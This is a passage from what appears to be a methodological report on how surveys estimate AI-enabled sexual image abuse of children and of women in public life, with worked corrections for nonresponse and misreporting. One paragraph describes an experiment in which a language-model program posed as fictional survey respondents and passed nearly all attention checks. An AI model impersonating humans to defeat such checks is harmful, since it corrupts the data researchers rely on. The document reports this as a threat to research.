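UNICEF used "disclosed" loosely, because about 11,000 children took part in the surveys and the 1.2 million is a projection from their answers. The word did at least indicate that the figure depends on what children reported. UNICEF USA kept the word and the limit to 11 countries when it repeated the figure. El Ciudadano's headline, *UNICEF Reports 1.2 Million Children Affected by AI-Generated Sexualized Images*, replaced "disclosed" with "affected," although the article mentioned the household surveys and the 11 countries.

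UNICEF's own publications made a similar change. The June brief from UNICEF Innocenti dropped the word "disclosed" and said the estimates suggested that people had used AI to make fake sexual material depicting at least 1.2 million children. In September, the main text of *Through Children's Eyes* stated as fact that people had used AI to make sexual images or videos of more than 1.1 million children. Only the appendix says that the children reported this themselves and warns that other children may not know that such images of them exist.

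In September, UNICEF estimated that 20 million children in 21 countries had experienced some form of technology-facilitated sexual exploitation or abuse in a single year. This is not an estimate of AI-enabled abuse, because UNICEF left the question about AI images out of the total. The headline of JURIST's *UNICEF reports 20 million children worldwide experienced tech-facilitated sexual exploitation* (2026) presented the figure as global, though the article mentioned the 21-country limit. The headline of UNICEF's own press release, *1 in 5 children across 21 countries have experienced tech-facilitated sexual exploitation* (2026), omitted that "1 in 5" applies to children who use the internet.

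The words "in the past year" can also mislead. All the surveys had ended by early 2025, and children in Serbia answered between April and July 2024, so the period they described began as early as spring 2023. A reader who saw UNICEF's statement in February 2026 could easily have thought it described 2025. Some versions of the statement also make the figure harder to check. For example, a copy on a UN information site for Western Europe leaves out the sample size and the scaling method.

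### Thorn's survey of young Americans

Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) reports an 18-minute online survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, conducted in September and October 2024. Six percent said that, to the best of their knowledge, someone had created deepfake nudes of them. The rate was also about 6 percent among those aged 13 to 17. It was 10 percent among both younger teenage boys and young adult women, but these groups were much smaller, so their rates are less certain.

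"To the best of your knowledge" is honest wording because respondents can report only what they know, but the count still misses victims who don't know about the images. Of the 24 respondents who said they had made deepfake nudes of someone else, 27 percent had never shared them, so the people in those images may never find out.

The wording could make the figure too high as a measure of AI-made nudes. Thorn defined deepfake nudes as "synthetic media creations" showing real people in "sexually suggestive or explicit" situations, which covers more than nudity. Some of the 24 creators also named general image editors such as Photoshop and Canva among their tools, so respondents may have counted pictures edited by hand. Only 41 percent had heard the term "deepfake nudes."

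If Thorn's 1,200 respondents were a simple random sample, the 6 percent would have a margin of error of about 1.3 points. Thorn's figure is three times UNICEF's average of 2 percent, but Thorn did not limit the question to the past year, included people up to age 20 and surveyed a different country. Thorn's broader measure of online sexual harm cannot be used to update the 6 percent, because it combines deepfake nudes with other experiences. Steel's 2026 figure for American teenagers is six times as high as Thorn's, but the two surveys used different questions and samples, so the difference does not measure growth.

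### The Children's Crime Survey for England and Wales

For years, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) interviewed children at home for its crime survey. Participation fell after the Covid-19 pandemic. Youell (2026) explains in *Making children's voices count* that the ONS responded by moving the survey online and inviting children directly. The new version received nearly four times as many responses.

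According to its survey guide, the ONS (2026) drew a random sample of children aged 10 to 15 from linked school and health service records. It invited 14,950 children and received 6,031 usable responses, a rate of 40 percent. Children answered on their own devices after a parent gave permission, and received a voucher. Because the invitations went to named children, the survey avoids the main weakness of opt-in panels, but it excludes children in residential care and boarding settings. The ONS also acknowledges that requiring parental permission may keep vulnerable children out, and that a parent may be present while a child answers.

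The first results appeared in September 2026. ONS (2026) reports that 12 percent of children aged 13 to 15 had received at least one sexual message in the past 12 months. Of these children, 51 percent had received photos and 26 percent had received videos. Two percent of the age group had sent a sexual message, and 11 percent of the senders, or about 0.2 percent of all children aged 13 to 15, said that someone had posted it or shown it to others without their agreement.

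Neither the bulletin nor the ONS's description of the questionnaire mentions AI or fake images. The bulletin reports nonconsensual sharing only for children who had sent a sexual message themselves. If a classmate nudified a girl's holiday photo and shared it around the school, she would not appear in that figure unless she had also sent such a message. The ONS plans to add questions on bullying and on being a victim of crime, where an item on altered sexual images would fit well. Because the ONS is starting a new series of statistics, adding the item now would not disrupt an existing trend.

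### Careless, false and automated respondents

Panel companies usually pay for each completed questionnaire, so members earn more if they answer quickly, sign up under several names or lie to qualify. Companies look for duplicate devices and implausibly fast answers, and they add attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer. These measures catch only some bad respondents. In a 2022 experiment, the Pew Research Center asked members of an opt-in sample whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12 percent of those under 30 said yes, although the true share is practically zero.

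If 4 percent of respondents answer yes or no at random, they add about 2 percentage points of false victims. At a true prevalence of 2 percent, that is as many false victims as real ones. Dropping everyone who fails an attention check can also remove genuine child respondents who read poorly or lose concentration.

Language models can now fill in questionnaires too. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that generated a fictional person, stored its earlier answers and wrote replies suited to that person's education. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 standard attention checks. The experiment did not measure how many panel members use such a program, and the share of automated answers remains uncertain. But models have improved since then, and researchers can no longer treat a passed attention check as good evidence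 that a human answered.

The direction of the resulting error is hard to predict. A program that imitates a typical teenager may report no abuse and lower the estimate, while one that answers yes to qualify for a better-paid survey will raise it. Inviting named people at known addresses, as the ONS does, makes mass fraud much harder, although a child who wants the voucher could still have a chatbot fill in the questionnaire. An interviewer in the home can see who is holding the tablet. Panel researchers can include a question like Pew's to roughly estimate how many respondents are making up answers, then publish the prevalence estimate with and without those who fail it.

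### How many people to survey

To find the sample size for an expected prevalence *p* and a desired margin of error *d*, researchers can rearrange the formula for the margin:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

For a prevalence of 2 percent and a margin of half a percentage point, this gives

*n* = 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² ≈ 3,012

If clustering or uneven weights double the variance, the survey needs about 6,024 respondents, or about 15,060 invitations at a 40 percent response rate. The ONS survey is almost exactly that size, but only its respondents aged 13 to 15 answer the questions about sexual messages. A sample of 1,000, like UNICEF's in each country, has a margin of about 0.9 points at this prevalence even without clustering. Estimating prevalence separately for boys and girls with the half-point margin would require twice as many respondents.

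Researchers could probably buy a much larger panel sample for the cost of 6,000 household interviews. If the true prevalence were 2 percent, a sample of 20,000 panel members would have a margin of error of only 0.2 percentage points. But if victims were twice as likely as others to take part, the estimate would typically be about 3.9 percent, with a narrow interval of 3.7 to 4.2 percent that excludes the true value.

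## Sampling public figures

Journalists, activists and politicians attract far more online abuse than most people, but a national survey reaches too few of them to produce useful figures. Researchers therefore sample them separately, and how well this works depends largely on whether a complete list of the group exists.

Parliaments have complete lists of their members, and election authorities have similar lists of candidates, but nobody has a full list of journalists or activists. Many journalists are freelancers who belong to no union, and a woman who makes videos about human rights may call herself a journalist, an activist, both or neither. In a repressive country, a list of activists would endanger everyone on it.

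Even a good list usually leaves out people who have quit. If abuse drives women out of journalism, a survey of working journalists will miss some of the worst cases. Politicians may also not see all the abuse sent to them. Their staff handle emails and letters and monitor their social media, according to *When the public turns hostile* (Bergia and Weinberg, 2026), a study for the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organization of national parliaments. A politician whose assistant deletes abusive messages could honestly report very few.

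Public figures are also easy to identify from their answers. If a party has only one woman under 40 in parliament, a table of results by party, sex and age will reveal her answers.

### The UN Women survey

The best-known survey of AI's role in the abuse of public figures covers open groups. UN Women commissioned it, and researchers ran it online in five languages from August 27 to November 13, 2025. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results that December. The researchers distributed the questionnaire through the trusted networks of UN Women, UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists, and through research partners, civil society groups and professional associations. This produced a snowball sample, which is built by asking organizations and respondents to pass the survey on. The researchers also invited people who had answered a similar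 survey in 2020 and agreed to help with future research.

After the researchers removed invalid responses, 1,588 people had answered the first question and 874 had completed the survey, including 641 women from 119 countries. The 714 people who stopped early may have included victims who found the questions distressing, which would make the final figures too low, and people who had little abuse to report, which would make them too high. Comparing the early answers of people who stopped with those of people who finished would give some idea of which effect was larger.

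Of the 641 women, 69.9 percent said they had personally experienced online violence in the course of their work. Another question was whether, to the best of their knowledge, "artificial intelligence technologies" had played a part in any online violence or abuse against them. Of the 558 women who answered it, 23.8 percent said yes, 71.7 percent said no and 4.5 percent preferred not to say. The published options do not include "don't know," so a woman who was unsure had to guess, decline to say or skip the question.

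The results also depend on which organizations passed the survey on. Among journalists and media workers, 19.4 percent reported AI involvement, compared with 28.2 percent of human rights defenders and activists and 30.3 percent of writers and other public communicators. If a sample contained only journalists and activists, with no overlap, the overall figure would be 21.6 percent with three journalists for every activist, but 26.0 percent if that ratio were reversed. The right mix is unknown because nobody knows how many people belong to each group. The groups also overlap because respondents could choose more than one profession, and the 641 women made 829 choices among the three categories.

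### One count, several percentages

The 23.8 percent corresponds to about 133 women. Dividing the same 133 by other totals gives quite different results.

| Women included in the total | Number | Share reporting AI involvement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Those who answered the AI question | 558 | 24% |
| All women in the analysis | 641 | 21% |
| Those who reported online violence in the course of their work | about 448 | about 30%, if all 133 are among them |

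At least 110 of the 558 women who answered the AI question had not reported online violence at work. Some of them may have experienced violence outside work, but others had probably experienced none and answered no about AI for that reason. The 24 percent is therefore not a true AI share among victims. It is also not the prevalence among all 641 women, because 83 of them did not answer.

The share among the 641 women would be 21 percent if none of those 83 women, and none of the 25 or so who preferred not to say, had experienced AI-assisted violence, and 38 percent if all of them had. The lower end is more plausible, since women with no violence to describe had an obvious reason to skip the question. The range assumes that the 133 women were right that AI was involved, and it applies only to the women in the sample.

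*Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the second report from the survey, gives results for specific acts. Women ticked all the experiences on a list that applied to them.

| Experience | All women | Journalists and media workers | Human rights defenders and activists | Writers and other public communicators |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deepfakes or manipulated images or video | 6% | 5% | 8% | 10% |
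| Personal images shared without consent | 12% | 9% | 15% | 15% |
| Unwanted sexual advances by private message | 27% | 24% | 33% | 40% |

Six percent of 641 women is about 38. Even if all 38 also said that AI was involved, about 95 of the 133 women who reported AI must have meant something else, perhaps machine-written insults, automated accounts or impersonation. The AI question does not define "artificial intelligence technologies," so some may even have meant the algorithms that spread abusive posts.

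The 6 percent does not measure deepfakes alone either, since "manipulated" also covers pictures edited by hand. It may also be too low, because people tend to report fewer items when ticking a list than when asked about each one separately. The 12 percent appears under a heading about "AI-enabled image-based abuse," but the images need not be fake or even sexual.

The figures for reporting to the police have a similar denominator problem. Posetti and colleagues write that a quarter of women who had experienced online violence reported it to the police. But the figure for journalists, 22.4 percent, is a share of 348 women, almost all the women journalists in the sample, and about a quarter of those 348 had not said that they experienced violence at work. If all the journalists who went to the police were among the roughly 265 who said they had experienced it, the rate for those victims would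 be about 29 percent.

### From respondents to all women in public life

Posetti and colleagues say in their methodology section that the results are "not generalizable," although they consider it legitimate to extrapolate many patterns. The warning is justified because the sample averages fewer than six women per country and researchers cannot calculate anyone's chance of being invited. But the first report also says that the survey "demonstrates the scale of the problem," which a sample of this kind cannot do.

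Publicity for the second report went further. UN Women's press release *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020* attributes the 12 percent to women human rights defenders, activists, journalists and other communicators, without limiting it to those surveyed. It omits the warning about generalizing and turns 27 percent into "nearly one in three." Davies's Euronews article, *'Virtual rape'*, gives the number of women and countries but does not explain how the researchers found respondents. It also refers to "only 15% of police taking legal action," but the finding was that 15 percent of the women had taken legal action.

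Of the 558 women who answered the question, 133 believed AI had played a part in online violence against them. This result does not support the more striking summary, "one in four women in public life."

### Surveys of parliaments

The IPU study shows that a complete list does not guarantee a representative sample. Between November 2024 and August 2025, researchers emailed a short questionnaire to every member of parliament in Argentina, Benin, Italy, Malaysia and the Netherlands, and sent reminders. The response rate was 48 percent in Argentina and 44 percent in Benin, but only 20 percent in the Netherlands and 10 percent in Italy. Bergia and Weinberg call the Italian results exploratory and did not run the statistical tests they used for the other countries.

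For a separate global survey, the researchers drew a random sample of 3,390 people from an IPU database of current and former parliamentarians, but only 115 replied, or 3.4 percent. Women made up 43.5 percent of respondents, compared with 27 percent of parliamentarians worldwide. The researchers weighted the results by sex and region, which does not correct for victims being more or less likely than others to reply.

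The main finding was that 71 percent of the 519 respondents had experienced violence from the public, online, offline or both. This figure combines national surveys, which asked about the past year, with a global survey, which asked about respondents' whole careers. It also depends heavily on who replied, since Argentina alone supplied 159 respondents, more than the entire global survey.

Some of the study's other percentages are also hard to interpret. According to the summary, 89 percent of men and 94 percent of women in the global survey reported online insults, but only 55 of the 115 respondents (48 percent) did. The higher figures are probably percentages of the respondents who had experienced online violence.

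The IPU's press release (2026) described "a broad survey of 519 MPs globally" but gave no response rates. Reuters' *Politicians facing worldwide surge in violence and abuse, survey finds* (2026) said the survey was designed to provide "a representative global picture," although Bergia and Weinberg state that the global results are not representative. The UN's *Violence against parliamentarians* attributed the 71 percent to "lawmakers globally."

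The survey provides little information about AI-enabled harassment. For Argentina, Benin, Italy and the global sample, the published categories of online violence are insults, fake news, threats, hacking, disclosure of personal information, sexual harassment and the circulation of sexual images. A cloned voice might count as fake news and a sexual deepfake as a sexual image, but the results would not separate either from older forms of abuse. One respondent in each of the three countries reported the circulation of sexual images, as did four in the global survey. Members may also be unaware of such images. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) linked 138 women and nine men in European parliaments to deepfake pornography through an audit that did not depend on their knowledge.

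### Surveys of candidates

Candidates are also a closed group, but only for a few weeks, and researchers have to reach them soon after a tiring campaign. In Britain, the Electoral Commission surveys them about abuse after elections. According to its *Research reveals unacceptable abuse and intimidation towards election candidates*, 430 candidates in the May 2024 elections in England responded, and 43 percent reported some kind of problem with harassment, threats or intimidation. When the survey listed specific situations, 56 percent said they had experienced at least one.

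The BBC's *Over half of general election candidates faced abuse* reports that 717 candidates in that July's general election responded, about 16 percent of the more than 4,500 who stood. The headline nevertheless describes candidates in general.

Results from different years can be hard to compare even when the same organization publishes them. Lepone (2026), in *Rise in local election abuse prompts call for stronger protections*, reports that 40 percent of respondents had problems in the 2026 local elections and that abuse rose 34 percent from the previous year. But the Electoral Commission's *No place for abuse and intimidation at May elections* (2026) gives 61 percent for the 2025 local elections in England, which would make 40 percent a decrease. The 40 and 61 percent figures may come from different questions, like the 43 and 56 percent figures for 2024.

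Reported abuse also varied widely by party in 2026, from 22 percent of Liberal Democrat respondents to 59 percent of Reform UK respondents. Suppose two parties with these rates field equal numbers of candidates. The true average is 40.5 percent, but if Reform candidates are twice as likely to respond, the survey average will be 46.7 percent. Because the researchers know every candidate's party, they can weight the two groups equally and remove this error. They could not do the same for journalists without knowing how many work in each part of the profession.

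Some survey questions about deepfakes measure what the public saw rather than what candidates experienced. *Over half of Senedd candidates experienced abuse during election campaign* (Betteley, 2026) covers the Electoral Commission's research on the 2026 election to the Welsh parliament. Of the candidates who responded, 54 percent reported harassment, intimidation or threats. The article also reports that 12 percent of people saw deepfake material before the election. Many of those people could have seen the same fake video of one candidate, so this figure does not measure how many candidates were targeted.

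*Written Evidence to the Public Bill Committee* (Collignon, 2026) describes the Representative Audit of Britain, an academic survey of all parliamentary candidates across successive general elections. Bergia and Weinberg report that 32.7 percent of its 1,495 respondents in 2017 had experienced harassment. A survey like this would be a good place to ask candidates whether anyone had made or shared a fake image, video or recording of them.

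### What nonresponse can do to the estimate

Bergia and Weinberg warn that members who have experienced violence may be more inclined to reply, while others may stay silent out of fear or stigma. For example, if 100 of a press association's 1,000 members have been the subject of a deepfake, and they are twice as likely to respond as the others, the measured prevalence will be 18 percent instead of the true 10 percent.

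If *s* is the share of victims in the sample and *k* is how many times as likely victims are to take part as other people, then

true prevalence = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

The assumption matters a lot for the UN Women figure of 23.8 percent. If women who believed they had experienced AI-assisted violence were twice as likely as other women to enter the sample and answer the AI question, the share among all women in these professions would be 13.5 percent. If they were half as likely, because the abuse had driven them offline, it would be 38 percent. Both figures illustrate how much fairly ordinary differences in participation could change the estimate, but neither is a correction, because the survey provides no way to estimate *k*.

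With a closed list, researchers can calculate bounds without assuming anything about the people who did not reply. If *r* is the response rate, then

lowest possible prevalence = *rs*

highest possible prevalence = *rs* + (1 − *r*)

In a hypothetical legislature of 200 members, 80 answer a survey, a response rate of 40 percent, and eight of them, or 10 percent of respondents, report being the victim of a sexual deepfake. Prevalence across the whole legislature could be anywhere from 4 percent, if none of the 120 nonrespondents is a victim, to 64 percent, if all of them are. The upper bound is implausible, but the survey alone cannot rule it out.

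Here are the same bounds for online violence in four of the parliaments that the IPU surveyed.

| Parliament | Replies | Respondents reporting online violence in the past year | Possible share of all members |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Argentina | 159 of 329 | 77% | 37–89% |
| Benin | 48 of 109 | 71% | 31–87% |
| Netherlands | 46 of 225 | 65% | 13–93% |
| Italy | 61 of 600 | 74% | 8–97% |

The percentages of respondents are fairly similar, but the bounds show how much less researchers know about Italy than about Argentina. These ranges assume that every answer is correct, so they would be wider if some members had forgotten incidents or did not know about them.

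### Better lists and follow-up

Researchers studying journalists in one country can build a partial list from union membership, press accreditation, newsroom directories and bylines. They need to remove duplicates, because someone on two lists would otherwise be about twice as likely to be selected. They should also look for people who have recently left the profession. A survey of politicians can similarly include former members and candidates from the previous election, some of whom may have quit because of abuse.

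Following up with nonrespondents is often more useful than recruiting more volunteers. In the imaginary legislature, the researchers could telephone a random 40 of the 120 nonrespondents and ask two or three questions. If all 40 answer and two report a sexual deepfake, the best guess is that six of the 120 are victims. Adding the eight from the original survey gives 14 out of 200, or 7 percent. With only two cases in the follow-up, this estimate is still imprecise, but its 95 percent interval of about 4 to 14 percent is far narrower than the range of 4 to 64 percent without the follow-up.

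The follow-up works only if most of the 40 take part. If half refuse, the researchers again have to guess whether victims are more common among those who refused. A short questionnaire, a call from someone the member trusts and a promise not to ask for details can all help.

### Respondent-driven sampling

The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced respondent-driven sampling in 1997 for groups that have no list of members. It resembles a snowball sample, but researchers record who recruits whom and limit how many people each respondent can invite. They start with a few members of the group and give each one perhaps three coupons with unique codes. People who use the coupons complete the survey and receive coupons of their own, and the process continues for several waves.

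Respondents also report how many members of the group they know. Well-connected people are more likely to receive a coupon, so analysts give them less weight. If *y* is 1 for a victim and 0 for anyone else, and *d* is the number of group members a respondent knows, a common estimate is

estimated prevalence = Σ(*y*/*d*) / Σ(1/*d*)

Suppose 40 of 100 journalists in a sample are victims. Each victim knows 40 journalists, and each non-victim knows 20. The unweighted estimate is 40 percent. Weighting each respondent by one divided by the number of journalists they know gives the victims a total weight of 40/40 = 1 and the others 60/20 = 3, so the estimate is 1/4, or 25 percent. Prominent journalists may have more contacts and also attract more abuse, so an unweighted estimate from a snowball sample could easily be too high.

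The method assumes that chains of acquaintance connect the whole group and that acquaintance runs both ways. Respondents need to count their contacts accurately and recruit from among them more or less at random. The recruitment chains must be long enough that the original participants no longer affect the result much, and the sample should be small compared with the group.

The assumption that respondents recruit their contacts at random is the most doubtful one in a survey of abuse. A woman who has been deepfaked may pass her coupons to colleagues who have had the same experience, because she thinks the survey concerns them. Weighting responses by number of contacts does not correct this. Researchers can reduce the problem by describing the survey as being about working conditions and asking respondents to invite, for instance, the next three colleagues they speak to.

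Respondent-driven sampling works better for journalists in one city or country than for women in public life across 119 countries, who do not form a single network. Its estimates also tend to be imprecise because respondents recruit their friends, and friends resemble each other. If this multiplied the variance by four, 640 respondents would give only as much precision as 160 chosen independently. Analysts cannot treat an ordinary snowball sample as a respondent-driven one unless the researchers recorded from the start who recruited whom and how many contacts each respondent had.

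### Protecting respondents from identification

Removing names is not enough to keep public figures anonymous. In the Argentine study, exactly one respondent reported that sexual images had circulated, and the results show that respondent's sex. A colleague who already knew of such a case could work out that the victim had probably taken part. Quotations carry a similar risk. One member in Benin described days of online attacks after calling for more women on communal councils, and people who followed that debate might recognize the member.

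Researchers can store contact details separately from answers and delete the link once follow-up ends. They can combine small parties, age groups or countries in published tables and withhold results based on a few people. They also have to check that readers cannot work out a withheld number by subtracting one table from another. Respondents should approve any quotation, since they know better than the researchers which details would identify them. With respondent-driven sampling, the recruitment records need as much protection as the answers, because they show which activists know each other.

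Researchers can also use chance to hide individual answers. Each respondent privately rolls a die, answers yes on a one and no on a six, and tells the truth on any other number. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is true, but analysts can still estimate prevalence because they know how often the die forces each answer. The forced answers make the estimate less precise. With 80 respondents and a prevalence of 10 percent, they would roughly double the margin of error for a simple random sample, from about 7 to 14 percentage points. That loss of precision may be acceptable in a survey of several thousand journalists, but a survey of a small parliament would reveal little.

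### When a network sample is the better choice

A snowball sample is often the best way to learn what forms abuse takes and to reach those most at risk. Activists have good reason to ignore a questionnaire from a stranger, but may answer one that a trusted organization sends. Private distribution also makes it harder for harassers to find the survey and fill it with false answers.

Such a sample can include people missing from official lists. A survey based on newsroom staff lists would have missed one journalist and community organizer, who told Posetti and colleagues that she had resigned in December 2023 under relentless pressure and was living on rice porridge.

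Targeted recruitment also finds more cases of rare abuse. If one in 200 journalists had been the subject of a sexual deepfake, a random sample of 600 would include about three. A sample recruited through organizations that support victims would not show how common the abuse was, but it might include 30 victims, enough to compare how they found out, what evidence they had that AI was used and whether anyone helped them.

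Researchers can then use these accounts to write better questions for a survey with a closed list. In the IPU study, one Italian member mentioned "image manipulation" in an open comment because the list of types of online violence did not include it. The next survey could ask every member about it directly.

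## How wrong answers distort estimates and how to correct them

Even a well-chosen sample gives a wrong estimate if enough people answer incorrectly. When abuse is rare, mistakes by non-victims can distort the estimate more than mistakes by victims, because there are far more non-victims.

### How a few false reports add up

If *p* is the true prevalence, then

observed rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

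The people who say yes in a survey include both victims and non-victims who say yes by mistake or on purpose. Suppose that the true prevalence, *p*, is 1 percent, sensitivity (the share of victims who say yes) is 80 percent and specificity (the share of non-victims who say no) is 99 percent. Out of 10,000 people, 100 are victims and 80 of them say yes. Of the other 9,900, 99 wrongly say yes. The survey records 179 cases, or 1.79 percent, and 55 percent of those cases are false.

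With these error rates, missed victims and false reports cancel out at a true prevalence of about 4.8 percent. The survey overestimates prevalence below that level and underestimates it above. If the abuse did not exist, the survey would still estimate its prevalence at 1 percent.

The public-health researcher David Hemenway made this argument in 1997 about Americans who use guns in self-defense. Estimates then ranged from 108,000 uses a year, based on the National Crime Victimization Survey, to 2.5 million, based on smaller telephone surveys. The high figure equals about 1.3 percent of the country's roughly 190 million adults. Even if the low figure were right, a survey could produce the high one if about 1.3 percent of nonusers falsely reported a use. The Harvard Injury Control Research Center's *Gun Threats and Self-Defense Gun Use* summarizes Hemenway's conclusion that claims of millions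 of uses are invalid. *Defensive Gun Uses*, a later study based on a new telephone survey, adds that false reports can produce a large overestimate even if every real user conceals the event.

Most wrong answers may be honest mistakes, such as misreading a question, ticking the wrong box or misremembering a date. In *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner studied a US election survey that asked the same people about their citizenship in 2010 and 2012. About 0.1 percent of those who said they were citizens in 2010 said in 2012 that they were not. Almost nobody loses citizenship, and citizens have little reason to pretend they are not citizens.

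Even this tiny error can produce a false finding. In an example from Ansolabehere and colleagues, 19,500 of 20,000 respondents are citizens, and about 19 of those citizens tick "noncitizen" by accident. If 70 percent of citizens vote, the data will contain about 13 "noncitizen voters" who are really citizens. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that such slips fully explained an earlier claim that noncitizens had voted. Richman, Earnest and Chattha, who had made that claim, argued in *Learning from small subsamples without cherry picking* (2016) that the evidence of noncitizen voting remained after they tested for response error.

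Some wrong answers can be identified because they are impossible. StatsChat's *Difficulties in interpreting rare responses in surveys* (2013) reports that in a large US study of young people, 45 of the 5,340 women who reported a pregnancy also gave answers implying that they had been virgins at the time. That is 0.8 percent, about as large as some estimates of AI-enabled abuse.

### Why underreporting does not settle the matter

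Kleck and Gertz (1997) replied to Hemenway's criticism of their gun survey in *The Illegitimacy of One-Sided Speculation*. They argued that he had considered only one kind of error, and that whether an estimate is too high depends on the balance between false positives and false negatives. They also argued that many people who use a gun in self-defense possess it illegally, which gives them a reason to deny the incident. A respondent could hide an incident just by saying no, while one who invented an incident had to give as many as 19 consistent answers about it on the telephone.

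Victims of sexual abuse have even stronger reasons to answer no in a survey, such as shame or fear of the person responsible. *Evaluation of Classification Error in a Survey on Sexual Assault Among College Students*, by Berzofsky, Krebs and colleagues, estimated both kinds of error using answers from about 15,000 women at nine US institutions in 2015. The women read a definition of unwanted sexual contact and then answered four differently worded questions about it. The study used latent class analysis, which infers each question's error rates from the pattern of agreement between the answers.

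The published results came from a question that asked how many times unwanted contact had happened. An estimated 9.9 percent of victims said it had not happened, and an estimated 0.6 percent of other women said it had. Correcting for these errors raised the rate from the published 10.2 percent to 10.7 percent, so underreporting slightly outweighed false reports.

The result would be different for a rarer kind of abuse. The table applies the four questions' error rates to true rates of 10.7 percent and 1 percent.

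| Question | Victims who say no | Others who say yes | Estimate if the true rate is 10.7% | Estimate if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Did it happen? | 17.9% | 0.6% | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| How many times? | 9.9% | 0.6% | 10.2% | 1.5% |
| Did any of these specific acts happen? | 7.3% | 1.3% | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| When did it last happen? | 21.2% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 1.9% |

When the true prevalence is 1 percent, all four questions overestimate it. The list of specific acts misses the fewest victims but gives the highest estimate, because it also picks up the most false reports. Asking about specific acts is still the best way to find victims, but a survey of rare abuse needs follow-up questions to screen out false reports.

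Latent class analysis can be seriously wrong when victims do not know what happened to them, because it assumes that a victim who answers one question wrongly is no more likely than other victims to answer the next one wrongly. A woman who has never heard of a fake image of herself will say no to all four questions, and the analysis will treat her as a nonvictim. For AI-made images, real sensitivity could therefore be far below 90 percent. If it were 19 percent, as in the invented chain from event to report, and 0.6 percent of nonvictims said yes, a true prevalence of 3 percent would appear as about 1.2 percent, even though about half of the people counted as victims would be false positives.

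The arguments on both sides of the gun debate therefore partly apply to deepfakes. Whether an estimate is too high or too low depends on how common the abuse is and how many victims know about it.

Kleck and Gertz's point about follow-up questions applies to careless answers too. If a survey counted people as deepfake victims only after they answered yes to three questions in a row, someone answering at random would be counted one time in eight. But someone who sincerely believes that a hand-edited video is a deepfake would answer yes to all three.

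### Working backward to the true rate

If researchers know a question's sensitivity and specificity, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate. Epidemiologists call the result the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the survey that recorded 1.79 percent, this gives

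(0.0179 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0079 / 0.79 = 0.01

or 1 percent, the figure the example started from. But the answer is very sensitive to the assumed specificity.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate, with sensitivity at 80% |
|---:|---:|
| 100% | 2.2% |
| 99.5% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 1.0% |
| 98.5% | 0.4% |
| 98% | Below zero |

Changing the assumed specificity by half a percentage point in either direction changes the corrected rate by about 60 percent, while lowering the assumed sensitivity from 80 to 70 percent only raises it from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. A corrected rate below zero means that at least one assumption is wrong or that the observed rate was unusually low by chance.

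The correction also magnifies sampling error. In a simple random sample of 2,000, the observed 1.79 percent has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. The correction divides that margin by 0.79, which raises it to about 0.7 points, so the corrected estimate runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.7 percent. This range assumes that the researchers know both error rates exactly, which they never do.

The same formula works for an AI share, except that the population is now the victims of a given kind of abuse. Sensitivity is the share of AI cases in which the victim says AI was involved, and specificity is the share of other cases in which the victim does not. In the Australian survey by Cubitt and colleagues, 26 percent of victims of image sharing said that AI was involved. If sensitivity is 60 percent and specificity 90 percent, the true share is

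(0.26 − 0.10) / 0.50 = 0.32

or 32 percent. If the figures are 90 and 80 percent, it is 0.06 / 0.70, or about 9 percent.

| | Specificity 80% | Specificity 90% | Specificity 95% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity 60% | 15% | 32% | 38% |
| Sensitivity 75% | 11% | 25% | 30% |
| Sensitivity 90% | 9% | 20% | 25% |

None of these combinations can be ruled out, because nobody has measured how well victims can tell AI from hand editing. Sensitivity matters more here than in the estimate of prevalence because AI cases are not rare among these victims. Sampling error widens the range further. The survey's confidence interval for the 26 percent figure was about 17 to 35 percent. Correcting it gives 15 to 49 percent under the assumptions that produced the 32 percent estimate, and zero to 21 percent under those that produced the 9 percent estimate.

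### Where the error rates could come from

Researchers usually measure error rates in a validation substudy, checking some respondents' answers against better evidence. For some topics, official records serve this purpose. *What leads to measurement errors* compared answers in three surveys with government records of who had received benefits. In the worst case, 59 percent of recipients did not report the benefit. False positives were much less common. Surveys about fake images can't be checked this way because no government keeps a comparable register of the people depicted.

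A substudy on AI would have to include victims who said no as well as those who said yes. Suppose that 26 percent of victims say AI was involved, and the researchers investigate 100 victims from each group. They confirm AI in 70 of the yes cases and discover it in 10 of the no cases. The corrected AI share is

0.26 × 0.70 + 0.74 × 0.10 = 0.256

or about 26 percent. It barely changes, although 30 percent of the yes answers were wrong, because the AI cases among the no answers make up for them. The same numbers imply a sensitivity of 71 percent and a specificity of about 90 percent, which other researchers could cautiously use for similar surveys.

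Checking prevalence this way is much harder. Even if researchers could somehow investigate 200 people who said no one had ever made a fake image of them, and found no such image, as many as 1.5 percent of people who said no could still be victims. That is higher than some estimates of the abuse's prevalence. A validation substudy is therefore more useful for estimating the AI share than for estimating how many victims the survey misses.

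Survey results can sometimes put an upper limit on the false positive rate without extra fieldwork. In UNICEF's surveys, 0.4 percent of children in Montenegro said someone had made an AI sexual image of them. Even if all of them were mistaken, the false positive rate there would be only about 0.4 percent, or up to 1 percent allowing for sampling error. If children elsewhere made mistakes at the same rate, false reports could not explain most of the 4.3 percent in North Macedonia. But the rate might differ between countries, for instance because of translation or differences in how much children know about AI.

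#### What forensic checks can confirm

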